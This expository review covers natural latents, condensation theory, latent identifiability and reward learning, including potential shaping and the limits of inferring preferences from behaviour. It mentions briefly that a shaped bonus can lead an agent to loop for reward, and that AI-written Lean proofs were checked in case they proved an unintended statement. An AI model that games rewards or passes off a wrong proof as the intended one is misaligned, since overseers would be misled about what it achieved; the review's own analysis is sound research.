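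The converse is false. The colour on the two slips, together with the roll of a die that neither slip records, is an exact stochastic natural latent, because neither slip helps anyone predict the roll. But a person who sees a slip still has log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of uncertainty about the roll, so the latent isn't deterministic. The colour with the roll of a different die is another exact stochastic natural latent, and neither latent is a function of the other. Strict isomorphism therefore fails for stochastic natural latents, which match only in what they reveal about the observables.

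The stochastic definition is still hard to do without, because it fits some of the standard examples better. The exact bias of a coin has infinitely many digits, and 1,000 flips reveal only the first one or two, so the flips fall far short of determining it. Under the stochastic definition, each redundancy error is only about half a bit, because a second batch of flips narrows the estimate of the bias by a factor of about √2.

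We could try to get a deterministic latent by rounding the bias, but the flips don't determine the rounded value if we keep too many digits, and the rounded value stops being a good mediator if we keep too few. The second problem affects Carol's median, which is close to the bias rounded to a single binary digit.

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of their conjecture that if two observables have a stochastic natural latent with small errors, they also have a deterministic one with comparable errors. They hoped the deterministic latent's errors would be only two or three times as large.

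The conjecture mattered because stochastic natural latents are easier to look for, while deterministic ones come with stronger guarantees. A researcher can test for the stochastic kind in a dataset by searching for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. An earlier draft by Wentworth and Lorell used the stochastic definition and guaranteed only that Alice's latent would be independent of the observables given Bob's. If the conjecture was true, a researcher who found a stochastic latent could replace it with a deterministic one that is unique up to approximate isomorphism. Otherwise, some observables might have a good stochastic latent that no deterministic latent approximates.

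The conjecture is easy to prove when there are no errors. The values of X₁ and X₂ then divide into separate blocks, such as the four colours of the slips. The block's label is a deterministic natural latent, and any other stochastic natural latent is that label plus noise. With errors, the blocks can overlap, as they do for a coin, so it is no longer clear where to draw the boundaries.

### The proof that failed

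Wentworth and Lorell announced a three-step proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. In a reader's example, the temperature of a room predicts whether a mirror is foggy and whether a person has goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, the exact temperature is an approximate stochastic natural latent, but neither observation determines it.

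1. Look at the mirror, and draw a new temperature at random from those that fit what it shows. This step is called resampling. Someone who knows the state of the mirror learns nothing more about the new temperature from the goose pimples, so one redundancy error is now exactly zero.
2. Among the latents that are at least as good as this one on all three errors, choose one that nobody can improve on one error without making another worse.
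3. Merge any values of the latent that give the same predictions about the mirror. In this example, only "cold enough to fog" and "not cold enough" would remain.

The first step needed a guarantee that resampling adds little error to the other conditions. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* claimed to show that if both redundancy errors are at most ε, the remaining one is at most 9ε after resampling.

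Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen spent about 20 hours trying to improve the factor of nine before finding that the argument for it was invalid. The argument began by replacing the latent with one that usually takes an uninformative value, which shrinks all the errors by the same factor. It then used an approximation to the KL divergence that is accurate only when the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities for each outcome is close to 1. Shrinking the probabilities doesn't change that ratio. For example, probabilities of 1% and 4% might become 0.001% and 0.004%, which are very close together but still differ by a factor of four.

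The resampling theorem itself was also false. Harwood and Gillen found an example in which the error rose more than tenfold. Further work on it produced examples in which the increase had no upper limit, so replacing nine with a larger number wouldn't make the theorem true. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar examples in their computer searches and dismissed them as numerical error. They now think there is a more than 80% chance that this is a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory.

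That estimate now looks too pessimistic. The flaw invalidated the 2025 proof of the conjecture and the plan to work only with deterministic natural latents. It didn't affect the theorem that a mediator determines a redund, the approximate isomorphism of deterministic natural latents, or the guarantee that Alice can translate her latent into Bob's. Their proofs don't use resampling, and the entropy inequality behind the central theorem takes only a few lines to check.

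### The choice of error measure

In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, David Lorell (2025) tried to rescue the proof by replacing the KL divergence with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures error by comparing each of two distributions with their average. Under this measure, no error after resampling exceeds five times the sum of the original three errors.

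A reader suggested why the two measures behave so differently. The KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability under the first distribution. A large discrepancy on a very rare outcome therefore adds almost nothing to the divergence at first, but can add much more if resampling makes that outcome more common. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives weight to both distributions, so it counts the discrepancy from the start.

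The error measure is therefore a free choice in the approximate theory, and here the truth of a theorem depended on it. In the exact theory the choice makes no difference, because both measures are zero under the same conditions. Lorell wrote that he wanted a better justification for whichever measure they adopted. One argument for the KL divergence is that it measures how many extra bits are needed when predicting the world with the wrong model, so a mind that needs to predict efficiently has reason to keep it low.

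### Partial results

In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026), Harwood and Gillen reported that they still believed the conjecture but couldn't prove it. They studied two deterministic latents that are always available. A constant has only a mediation error, equal to the information that X₁ and X₂ share, I(X₁;X₂). A copy of X₁ has only a redundancy error, H(X₁|X₂). Some deterministic latent therefore always has an error no larger than the smallest of I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁).

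A reader disproved a claim that would have implied the conjecture, namely that every stochastic latent has an error of at least some fixed fraction of that smallest quantity. In the counterexample, each observable is a string of 2k random bits, and the two strings share their first k bits but are otherwise independent. The shared bits are a natural latent with zero error, but all three quantities equal k bits.

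Harwood and Gillen came closest to a proof for two binary variables that each take either value half the time, such as the bit and its noisy copy. The best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the stochastic latent they believed was best. They proved that no small change improves that stochastic latent, but not that it is the best overall. Searches over pairs of three-valued variables found ratios of about 1.79.

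### The 2026 proof

On 11 August 2026 Lorell published a new proof that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some function of the observables has a total deterministic error of at most 1,771 times the total stochastic error of any latent. Each total is the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors, measured with the KL divergence as before. The same function works for every stochastic latent, and the proof needs no other assumptions about the distribution.

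Lorell spent about a month getting large language models to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step. The models could still have proved something other than the intended statement. However, another researcher had already written his own Lean version of the conjecture without AI, and he derived it from Lorell's files with a little extra code. He also ran the result through a stricter checker designed to catch cheating. Other readers examined the definitions and found no problem, so an error in the theorem is unlikely. Lorell described the proof as unfit for human readers and didn't write it out in prose. So far it gives little insight into why the conjecture is true and no practical method for finding the deterministic latent.

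Contributors soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96. Another contributor reported a proof that it can't be below 1.948, which is higher than any ratio in the January searches. A Lean proof also covers more than two observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

The size of the theorem's factor matters in practice. A constant latent has a total error equal to the information that the observables share. If they share one bit, a factor of 96 guarantees a smaller error than a constant latent's only when the stochastic latent's errors add up to less than about a hundredth of a bit. For Carol's coin, the errors of the exact bias add up to about one bit, so the theorem allows the deterministic latent an error of about 96 bits. Her two batches share only 3.9 bits, so a constant latent has a far smaller error than the theorem guarantees. A factor of two would give a useful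 guarantee, because it would limit the error to about two bits.

The theorem also limits only the sum of the errors. The bit and its noisy copy are a counterexample to a stronger version that one participant in the discussion wanted, in which the deterministic latent has to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one. Suppose a latent reveals A with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. Its redundancy error is 1% of 0.08 bits, and it mediates slightly better than a constant. A deterministic latent that mediates at least as well can't be constant, and every non-constant one has redundancy errors of at least 0.08 bits in total, a hundred times as much. Revealing A less often can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

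### The largest redund

Wentworth and Lorell offered a second bounty in May 2025, for settling whether an approximately deterministic maximal redund always exists. A maximal redund is a redund that determines every other redund. Any two maximal redunds determine each other, so a maximal redund is unique up to isomorphism, as a natural latent is. Unlike a natural latent, it doesn't have to be a mediator. For example, the maximal redund for two flips of a coin with unknown bias is a constant.

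In the exact case, a maximal redund always exists. If each observable determines both R and S, it also determines the pair (R, S), so we can combine all the redunds into one. This argument fails for approximate redunds because their errors can add up. Combining two redunds with errors of 0.01 bits each can give an error of 0.02 bits, and combining a hundred can give an error of 1 bit.

A positive answer would give every pair of observables well-defined shared information, including the many that have no natural latent. The 2026 theorem doesn't provide this, because it is useful only when a good stochastic natural latent exists. The question appears to be open, since Lorell mentioned no progress on redunds when replying to a reader who asked about it in August 2026.

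## Condensation and identifiability: uniqueness for many concepts at once

A natural latent is one variable that all the observables share, but most descriptions of the world need many concepts, each about only some of the observables. Suppose there are four observables, two of them copies of a coin flip *a* and two of them copies of another flip *b*. They have no natural latent, even though the first two share *a* and the last two share *b*. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, proposed in 2025, handles such cases. It divides a description of the world into many latents, records which observables each latent helps explain, and shows when two such divisions must agree.

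### Filing information by subject

Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with an information desk. The clerks answer questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to. A visitor asks several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The manager wants the clerks to carry as little text as possible. A notebook on differential equations, tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, saves text whenever a visitor asks about both. Ordinary compression would put everything into one short file, but the clerk would have to fetch the whole file for every question. In *Condensation & Relevance* (2026), Demski calls the aim local relevance, meaning that a small part of the information is enough to answer a typical question.

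In the mathematical version, the questions are a list of given variables, X₁, …, Xₙ. A latent Y_B contributes to a set B of these variables, and the latents that contribute to a variable must together determine it. A latent is "above" Y_B if it contributes to everything in B and to at least one other variable. For a question about a set A of variables, the clerk reads every latent that contributes to any of them. The conditioned score is the cost:

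score(A) = Σ H(Y_B | the latents above Y_B), summed over every B that overlaps A.

The formula uses conditional entropy because the clerk always fetches the latents above Y_B too, and can use them to interpret Y_B. Since the latents the clerk reads must determine the answer, the score can't be lower than the answer's entropy, H(X_A). A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every question.

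Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then independently "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic carries one bit, and the choice of each word within the topic carries another. We can file this information in several ways, with these costs in bits:

| How the information is filed | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
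|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one latent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic under words 2 and 3, word 1 in full | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic under all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the last filing is perfect. The others either store the topic twice or make the clerk read about words that nobody asked about. These are the only two ways to waste bits, as we can see by splitting the excess cost:

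score(A) − H(X_A) = D(P‖Q) + H(L_A | X_A).

L_A stands for all the latents the clerk reads, P for their true joint distribution, and Q for the distribution they would have if each depended only on the latents above it. Filing each word in its own latent takes one extra bit for words 1 and 2, because their latents share the topic and no latent above them accounts for it. Putting everything in one latent takes two extra bits for word 1, because knowing that word leaves two bits of the latent unknown.

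### What has to match

A perfect condensation has neither kind of waste. Each latent is therefore a function of any single variable it contributes to, and the latents depend on one another only through the ones above them. Eisenstat proved that these conditions are also sufficient for a condensation to be perfect.

His exact uniqueness result, Theorem 5.15, is that if Y and Z are perfect condensations of the same given variables, then Y↑B and Z↑B are functions of each other for every set B. Here Y↑B is Y_B together with all the latents above it, and Z↑B is defined the same way.

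The theorem that a mediator determines every redund gives a short proof. Take B = {1, 2}:

1. Every latent in Y↑B contributes to both X₁ and X₂, so anyone can compute Y↑B from either variable. It is a redund.
2. In the other condensation, one group of latents determines X₁ and another determines X₂. The latents that belong to both groups are exactly Z↑B, and the two groups are independent given these. Z↑B is therefore a mediator between X₁ and X₂.
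3. So Z↑B determines Y↑B. The same argument with Y and Z swapped gives the other direction.

For B = {1, 2, 3}, we can repeat the argument with Z↑{1, 2} in place of X₁ and X₃ in place of X₂. We repeat it once more for each further variable.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that Y_B and Z_B match on their own. Suppose Alice and Bob both file the topic under all three words and use one more bit for each word. Alice writes 0 for "cat" and "hammer" and 1 for "dog" and "saw", while Bob writes 0 for "cat" and "saw" and 1 for "dog" and "hammer". Both condensations are perfect, but Alice's bit for a word carries no information about Bob's unless the topic is also known, in which case either bit determines the other. A researcher who compared the latents one at a time would wrongly conclude that Alice and Bob had almost nothing in common.

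The isomorphism of natural latents is a special case. Given a natural latent N over some observables, we can file N under all of them and file each observable under itself. Answering a question A then takes H(N) plus the entropy of each observable in A given N. These terms add up to H(N, X_A) because N is a mediator, and this equals H(X_A) because N is a redund, so the condensation is perfect. Nothing can be above N, so if N′ is another natural latent, the theorem matches N with N′ alone.

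The four bits from the start of this section also have a perfect condensation, with *a* filed under the first two observables and *b* under the last two. But some simple sets of variables have none. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin flips, and let X₃ record whether they differ. Any two of these variables are independent, so a latent that can be computed from either of two variables alone must be constant. A perfect condensation therefore couldn't have any shared latents, and without them the three variables would have to be independent. They aren't, because any two determine the third.

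We can avoid storing extra information by filing X₁ under variables 1 and 3 and X₂ under variables 2 and 3, but this wastes one bit on questions about X₃ alone. The variables have symmetric roles, so we could instead treat X₁ or X₂ as the one computed from the others, with the same amount of waste. All three filings therefore score the same, although they differ in which variables share a latent.

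### When the scores are only close to perfect

A more realistic example has 36 points in the plane that fall into four clusters. The clusters form two groups, with nearby centres within each group, and all four have the same rough shape. Three models could describe these points:

- One model generates the points in sequence, using all the earlier points to predict the next. It has a perfect score for questions about an opening stretch of the sequence, but a question about the last point alone requires everything before it.
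- Another model draws a single vector of random numbers and uses a neural network to turn it into all 36 points. It scores well only when the question is about all of them.
- The third model has a latent for the centre of each group, one for the centre of each cluster, and one for the common shape. Its score is near the minimum for most questions.

The third model isn't perfect, because one point shows only roughly where the centre of its cluster is. Condensation works best when a small sample of observations nearly determines the latents, as it does here.

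Eisenstat proved the objectivity theorem (Theorem 6.8) for imperfect scores. Suppose we want to know whether Bob's latents determine a concept R in Alice's model. We choose several groups of observations that each nearly reveal R, then find the latents in Bob's model that contribute to every group. These latents determine R up to an error of at most the uncertainty about R that each group leaves, plus the dependence between Bob's latents that his hierarchy does not explain, measured at each step of combining the groups. Each step uses the same entropy inequality that limits the error for approximate natural latents.

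Choosing larger groups reduces the uncertainty about R, but more of Bob's latents are likely to contribute to every large group. Alice's concept then matches a wider collection of Bob's latents, many of which may have little to do with it.

Eisenstat defines an "almost perfect" condensation to describe when the theorem gives a useful answer. Such a condensation has a limited number of latents, which depend on one another almost entirely through the hierarchy, and each latent is nearly determined by any large enough sample of the observations it contributes to. Two almost perfect condensations should match latent by latent if different latents also contribute to clearly different sets of observations, though Eisenstat has described this result only informally. A low conditioned score implies the conditions on dependence and sampling, but the converse needs a stronger sampling condition.

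Eisenstat considers several details of the definition somewhat arbitrary. For example, it applies the same error limit to different quantities for no obvious reason. It also counts observations, although their number can be a poor guide to how much they reveal. If each observation is the colour of one point in a picture, a hundred points scattered over a tree show its outline better than a hundred points on one leaf. Eisenstat proposes letting the user specify which samples are good enough. This adds a free choice, and he would like a theorem that makes that choice approximately unique.

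Eisenstat also lacks realistic examples. In one example that works, which he calls artificial, each observation is the sum of rolls of two dice from a large collection, and the latents are the dice's unknown biases.

A random walk shows why one-to-one matching may be too strong a requirement. A walker takes 1,000 steps, each equally likely to be forward or back, and the observations are the positions after each step. Alice can use the position at step 500 as a latent that separates the first half of the walk from the second, then split each half in the same way. Bob can do the same but start at step 510. Each hierarchy explains the dependence between its latents exactly. But knowing the position at step 510 still leaves about 2.7 bits of uncertainty about the position at step 500. If Bob's finer divisions include steps 499 and 501, those two positions together reduce the uncertainty to half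 a bit. So a few of Bob's latents together nearly determine one of Alice's, even though none of them matches it individually.

Like the random walk, many natural patterns have structure at every scale. If condensation guarantees only few-to-one matches for these patterns, two agents could still translate between their descriptions, but neither could expect to find a single counterpart for each of its concepts.

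### The choices that condensation leaves open

Both agents must start with the same given variables and assign them the same probabilities. Demski thinks of the given variables as questions that interest us, because any division of raw observations into variables already imposes concepts. Grouping the four bits differently changes the condensation, just as it changes the natural latent.

Renaming a variable's values doesn't affect any score. But a reader of Demski's review noticed that adding a constant variable gives a model that isn't equivalent to the original under Eisenstat's definition, which requires both models to have the same number of variables. This flaw is minor, because excluding constants would fix it.

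The retrieval rule, which requires the clerk to fetch every notebook with a matching tag, matters more. Demski finds it artificial and thinks the main argument for it is the theorems that follow from it. If the clerk could choose freely, the manager could write a separate compressed answer to every possible question, and shared concepts would be unnecessary. A storage penalty would discourage this, but then the result would depend on how heavily storage is weighted relative to retrieval. The score also doesn't include how much computation an answer takes.

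The algorithmic version of condensation replaces entropy with the lengths of programs and strings, as Kolmogorov complexity does. For two red squares on a black background, *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* suggests a string for "red square", one for each particular square, one for the background colour, and a main program that combines them. The method fails on a long random string in which 70% of the bits are ones. Each bit has an entropy of about 0.88 bits, but a separate string for it must be at least one bit long, so recording the 70% doesn't make the description shorter. Eisenstat proposes having the main program assign probabilities to the other strings, and scoring each string by its probability instead of its length.

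### Identifiability: when data determine the hidden variables

Statisticians study the closely related question of whether a model is identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the observed data determines the model's hidden parts up to a stated class of changes. The same question arises in inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Condensation compares two good descriptions with each other, whereas identifiability theorems usually assume that true hidden variables produced the data and address whether a model that fits the data must recover them.

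One of the oldest negative results concerns intelligence tests. Charles Spearman explained the correlations between people's scores by a general factor, g, which affects every test. In a review of Spearman's 1927 book, E. B. Wilson pointed out that several different variables could serve as g. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) describes the long dispute that followed and shows that the problem remains even when the number of factors and the strength of their effects are known exactly.

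Suppose four tests each get a fifth of their variance from g and the rest from independent noise, with everything normally distributed. The best estimate of g from the four scores, ĝ, accounts for only half of the variance of g. Let s = g − ĝ be the part of g that can't be predicted from the scores, and define another factor, g′ = ĝ − s. Then g′ has the same variance as g and the same correlation with every test, and the tests are independent given g′. So g′ meets every condition that the model places on g. But the correlation between g and g′ is zero, so a person with a high g is no more likely than anyone else to have a high g′.

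In general, the correlation between two such factors can be as low as 2ρ² − 1, where ρ² is the share of g's variance that the tests explain. With a hundred tests of the same quality, ρ² is about 0.96 and the correlation is at least 0.92. Peeters shows that the indeterminacy disappears as the number of observed features grows to infinity.

Natural latents explain why more tests help. Both g and g′ are mediators, but with only four tests neither is close to a redund. With many tests, g can be estimated well from either half of the tests, so it becomes an approximate natural latent.

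In the 1980s David Bartholomew argued that factor indeterminacy is only ordinary uncertainty about g, which a probability distribution over its values can express. Peeters disagrees that this solves the problem. A distribution for each person's g describes how little we learn about it from the tests, but doesn't make g and g′ the same variable.

### Recovering concepts one at a time

When there are several hidden factors, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify them. Suppose two independent concepts, each with the same normal distribution, produce a picture. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, we get two new variables that are also independent and normally distributed. A model that takes these new variables and reverses the rotation before producing a picture will produce exactly the same pictures. Each new variable mixes both original concepts, but we can't tell from the distribution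 of pictures which pair produced them.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses labelled classes to resolve this. A shark and a turtle both have the concept "ocean", but only the shark has "predator" and only the turtle has "shell". Suppose one class label affects only the first concept and another affects only the second. If we rotate the concepts, each label affects both new variables, giving four connections between labels and concepts instead of two. Choosing the model with fewer connections therefore gives the original pair.

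Their theorem for pairs of classes shows that the concepts unique to one class can be separated from those of the other. With enough variety across classes, they recover every class-dependent concept, up to reordering the concepts and transforming each one separately. This is stronger than the condensation result in one respect, because each concept has its own counterpart.

The stronger result also requires more assumptions. The concepts must determine the observations through a smooth, reversible function, and the class-dependent concepts must be independent of one another given the labels. The learned model must also have no more connections than the true one. If every label affects every concept, the original and rotated models have equally many connections, so this requirement doesn't rule out the rotated one. If the variety condition holds for only some of the concepts, Zheng and colleagues'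 guarantee still covers those. Someone must also supply the class labels, which is a free choice similar to that of the given variables in condensation.

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) has a theorem about language models trained to predict the next word. The theorem assumes that the preceding text nearly determines the hidden concepts, and that the possible next words are varied enough. A model's internal representation of the text is then a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of each concept's values, plus a constant. The theorem doesn't specify the mixture, so a researcher still has to separate the concepts. The first assumption resembles one half of the condition for a redund, since the concept must be nearly readable from one source, the text.

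In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe that most existing guarantees of this sort apply only to particular kinds of models, and propose a framework to unify them. At present, using an identifiability theorem requires knowing which assumptions the data satisfy, but with real data the hidden variables aren't available for checking them.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

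Kirchner tested the condensation score on features from small language models, including GPT-2 small, using 50,000 short texts. Some features came from a sparse autoencoder, which looks for directions in a network's activations of which only a few are active at once. Others came from principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions with the most variation, and random directions served as a control. Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable, filed it under the word positions it correlated with, and compared the resulting score with the score from filing each word separately.

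On artificial data with seven known shared concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible saving. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, ahead of PCA and the random directions. But PCA did best when the shared concept was which of 50 words came first. The sparse autoencoder used separate features for individual words, and a few such features cover less of the list than a few broad categories do. On random passages from the web, every method scored within about 0.1 bits of separate filing. Kirchner attributes this to using word positions as the given variables, since a topic or phrase can begin anywhere in a random passage.

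These experiments compare methods for finding features, and Kirchner stresses that they don't test whether two good condensations agree. He proposes training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their concepts match. This would be a fairly weak test of natural abstraction, because both autoencoders would learn from the same network and text.

Shared training data is also a problem for the findings, cited by Wentworth and Lorell, that different networks develop similar representations. Two networks that learned from the same data may agree because of quirks in that data, such as which subjects people choose to photograph or write about. Agreement would still be useful evidence that the theorems apply in practice, since the theorems assume that both agents have the same distribution over the same variables. But to find out whether the world leads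 different minds to the same concepts, researchers would need networks that learned about the same things from independently collected data. They would also need to check that the networks' individual concepts match, because two networks could represent the same information but divide it into concepts differently.

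## Goals and goal-directedness: what behaviour settles

A reward function is also a hidden variable, so an observer has to infer from an agent's behaviour which rewards, if any, explain it. Researchers studying this inference have worked out which rewards lead to the same behaviour. Their uniqueness result shows that any two measures of the distance between reward functions agree up to constant factors if they meet two natural conditions. Results on measuring how goal-directed a system is are weaker, because listing the system's options differently can change its score.

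### Rewards that lead to the same choices

The agent at the fork can go left into a room with a reward of 1, or right through a corridor into a room with a reward of 3. Here, for convenience, we attach rewards to steps instead of states, so the reward for the first step isn't discounted. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

Designers who want an agent to learn faster often add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Suppose they add a bonus of 1 for entering the corridor, and the agent can also step back to the fork. It can collect the bonus on every second step forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3. Going straight to the right-hand room is worth 3.7, so the best policy is to walk back and forth and never enter a room. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known bugs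 in reward shaping to bonuses of the wrong form.

The right form starts from a potential, a function Φ that gives a number to each state and is zero where the task ends. Potential shaping replaces the reward R₁ with

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. Suppose the corridor has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of zero.

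| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fork to left room | 1 | 1 |
| Fork to corridor | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Corridor to right room | 3 | 3 + 0 − 10 = −7 |
| Corridor back to fork | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

Going right is now worth 9 − 0.9 × 7 = 2.7, as before. Walking into the corridor and back is worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by repeating it. In general, each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, and the discounting makes the two cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same.

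The theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also has a converse. Any change to the rewards other than potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number can lead to suboptimal policies, unless we assume something more about the environment. Even adding a constant to every step's reward can do this. Subtracting 2 from the reward for each step in the fork example makes going left worth −1 and going right worth −2 + 0.9 × 1 = −1.1, so the agent should now go left. A constant is harmless in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem because it is added once to every outcome, but here it is added more times on a longer path.

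### What different kinds of behaviour reveal

An observer who knows the environment can often narrow down the possible rewards, but how far depends on what the observer sees. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains undetermined about the reward for several kinds of data, even when the data is unlimited.

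Redistribution, which is often undetectable, is any change to the rewards that keeps the expected reward of every action in every state the same. For example, if a step leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 2 and 2, so an agent that maximizes expected reward treats them alike. Redistribution can also change the rewards of impossible steps in any way.

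| What the observer knows | Changes of reward that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to unreachable steps |
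| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Changes to impossible steps |

Optimal behaviour reveals little about the strength of preferences. At the fork, an optimal agent goes right whenever the reward in the right-hand room is more than 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1, so an observer can't tell a reward of 3 from a reward of 300. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but makes them less often when they would lose it more reward. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β is a positive number that sets how reliable the agent is. With β = 1, it goes right about 85% of the time if the right-hand room has a reward of 3, but only 69% of the time if the reward is 2. The observer can therefore work out the size of the reward from how often the agent makes mistakes.

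For the same reason, noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones. A perfect judge shows only which of two histories is better, while a judge who errs more often on close cases also shows by how much. But this extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The observer must also know β, because doubling every reward and halving β produces the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues point out that real people are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

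Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Most of these data sources are enough to find an optimal policy for the same environment. Perfect comparisons are an exception, because a ranking alone doesn't determine choices between gambles.

The ambiguity becomes much more serious when the environment changes. Suppose a step leads to two rooms with equal probability, and the true rewards are 2 and 2. Rewards of 1,002 and −998 fit the same data, since their average is also 2. If the probabilities shift to 60% and 40%, the true expected reward is still 2, but the learned one becomes 202, or −198 if the two learned rewards are swapped. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of redistribution can produce any expected reward for every action whose transition probabilities have changed, whether the behaviour is optimal or Boltzmann-rational. The result requires a reward that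 can depend on where a step leads. If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, redistribution changes nothing, so the format of the reward function is a free choice with large consequences.

Watching the agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. In the example, an observer who also sees the agent act when the probabilities are 60% and 40% can rule out the extreme rewards.

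### Goals or irrationality?

These results all assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which maps any reward function to a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes.

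Suppose a woman smokes every morning, although by ordinary standards she would rather not. At least four explanations produce exactly the same behaviour:

1. She would rather not smoke, but her planner gives too much weight to immediate relief.
2. Her planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and her reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for everything else.
3. She has no preferences at all, and her planner outputs this behaviour for any reward function.
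4. She wants the opposite of everything in the first explanation, and her planner treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line, because for any policy there is a planner (a map from reward functions to policies) that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. Observing a person in more environments doesn't help identify their reward function, since the result assumes that the observer already knows what they would do in every state. Asking them doesn't help either, because their answers are also actions that the planner must account for.

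This matters for an AI system that tries to help her. Regret is the expected reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the system does, its regret under at least one of them is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved this for a system that sees only a corrupted version of its reward.

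Scientists usually deal with an excess of hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and show that it doesn't single out the sensible explanation:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes a very short program. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
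2. Given the policy, a few lines of code are enough to construct the second or third explanation. These are therefore within a small constant of the simplest explanation possible.
3. Turning the first explanation into the fourth takes only two changes of sign, so their complexities are also within a small constant of each other.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these operations are short. The sensible explanation would be the simplest in a language that encodes it as a single 0. Similarly, one can make any chosen string simple by changing the reference machine.

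A small constant can still matter under a prior that halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit, since ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the sensible explanation to be shorter, and which explanation is shorter may depend on the language used to describe them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the second and third. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to specify the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and one person's judgment may change with the order of the questions. This makes the conjecture plausible,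 but even if it is false, a simplicity prior still can't reliably distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

People infer one another's goals and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans want and how they go wrong, and call these normative assumptions. Boltzmann rationality is one candidate, though it fails when people make systematic mistakes. The theorem allows other normative assumptions, but behaviour can't determine which to use.

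### A unique way to compare rewards

A researcher who has supplied the necessary assumptions and learned a reward function needs a distance between reward functions to judge how close it is to the intended one. Comparing the two step by step doesn't work, because multiplying every reward by a thousand makes a large difference at each step without changing any preference. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs makes only a small difference at each step, even though it reverses every preference.

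Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, start from a theorem by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate. In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if one can turn into the other through potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", is a family of distances that ignore exactly these changes. Each is computed in three steps:

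1. Replace each reward function with one standard representative of all the functions that shaping and redistribution can turn it into.
2. Divide the result by its size, which removes the effect of scale. If it is zero everywhere, leave it alone.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

One way to do the first step is to fix a policy π and let V(s) be the expected discounted reward of following π from state s. The standard reward for taking action a in state s is then the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s). This is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

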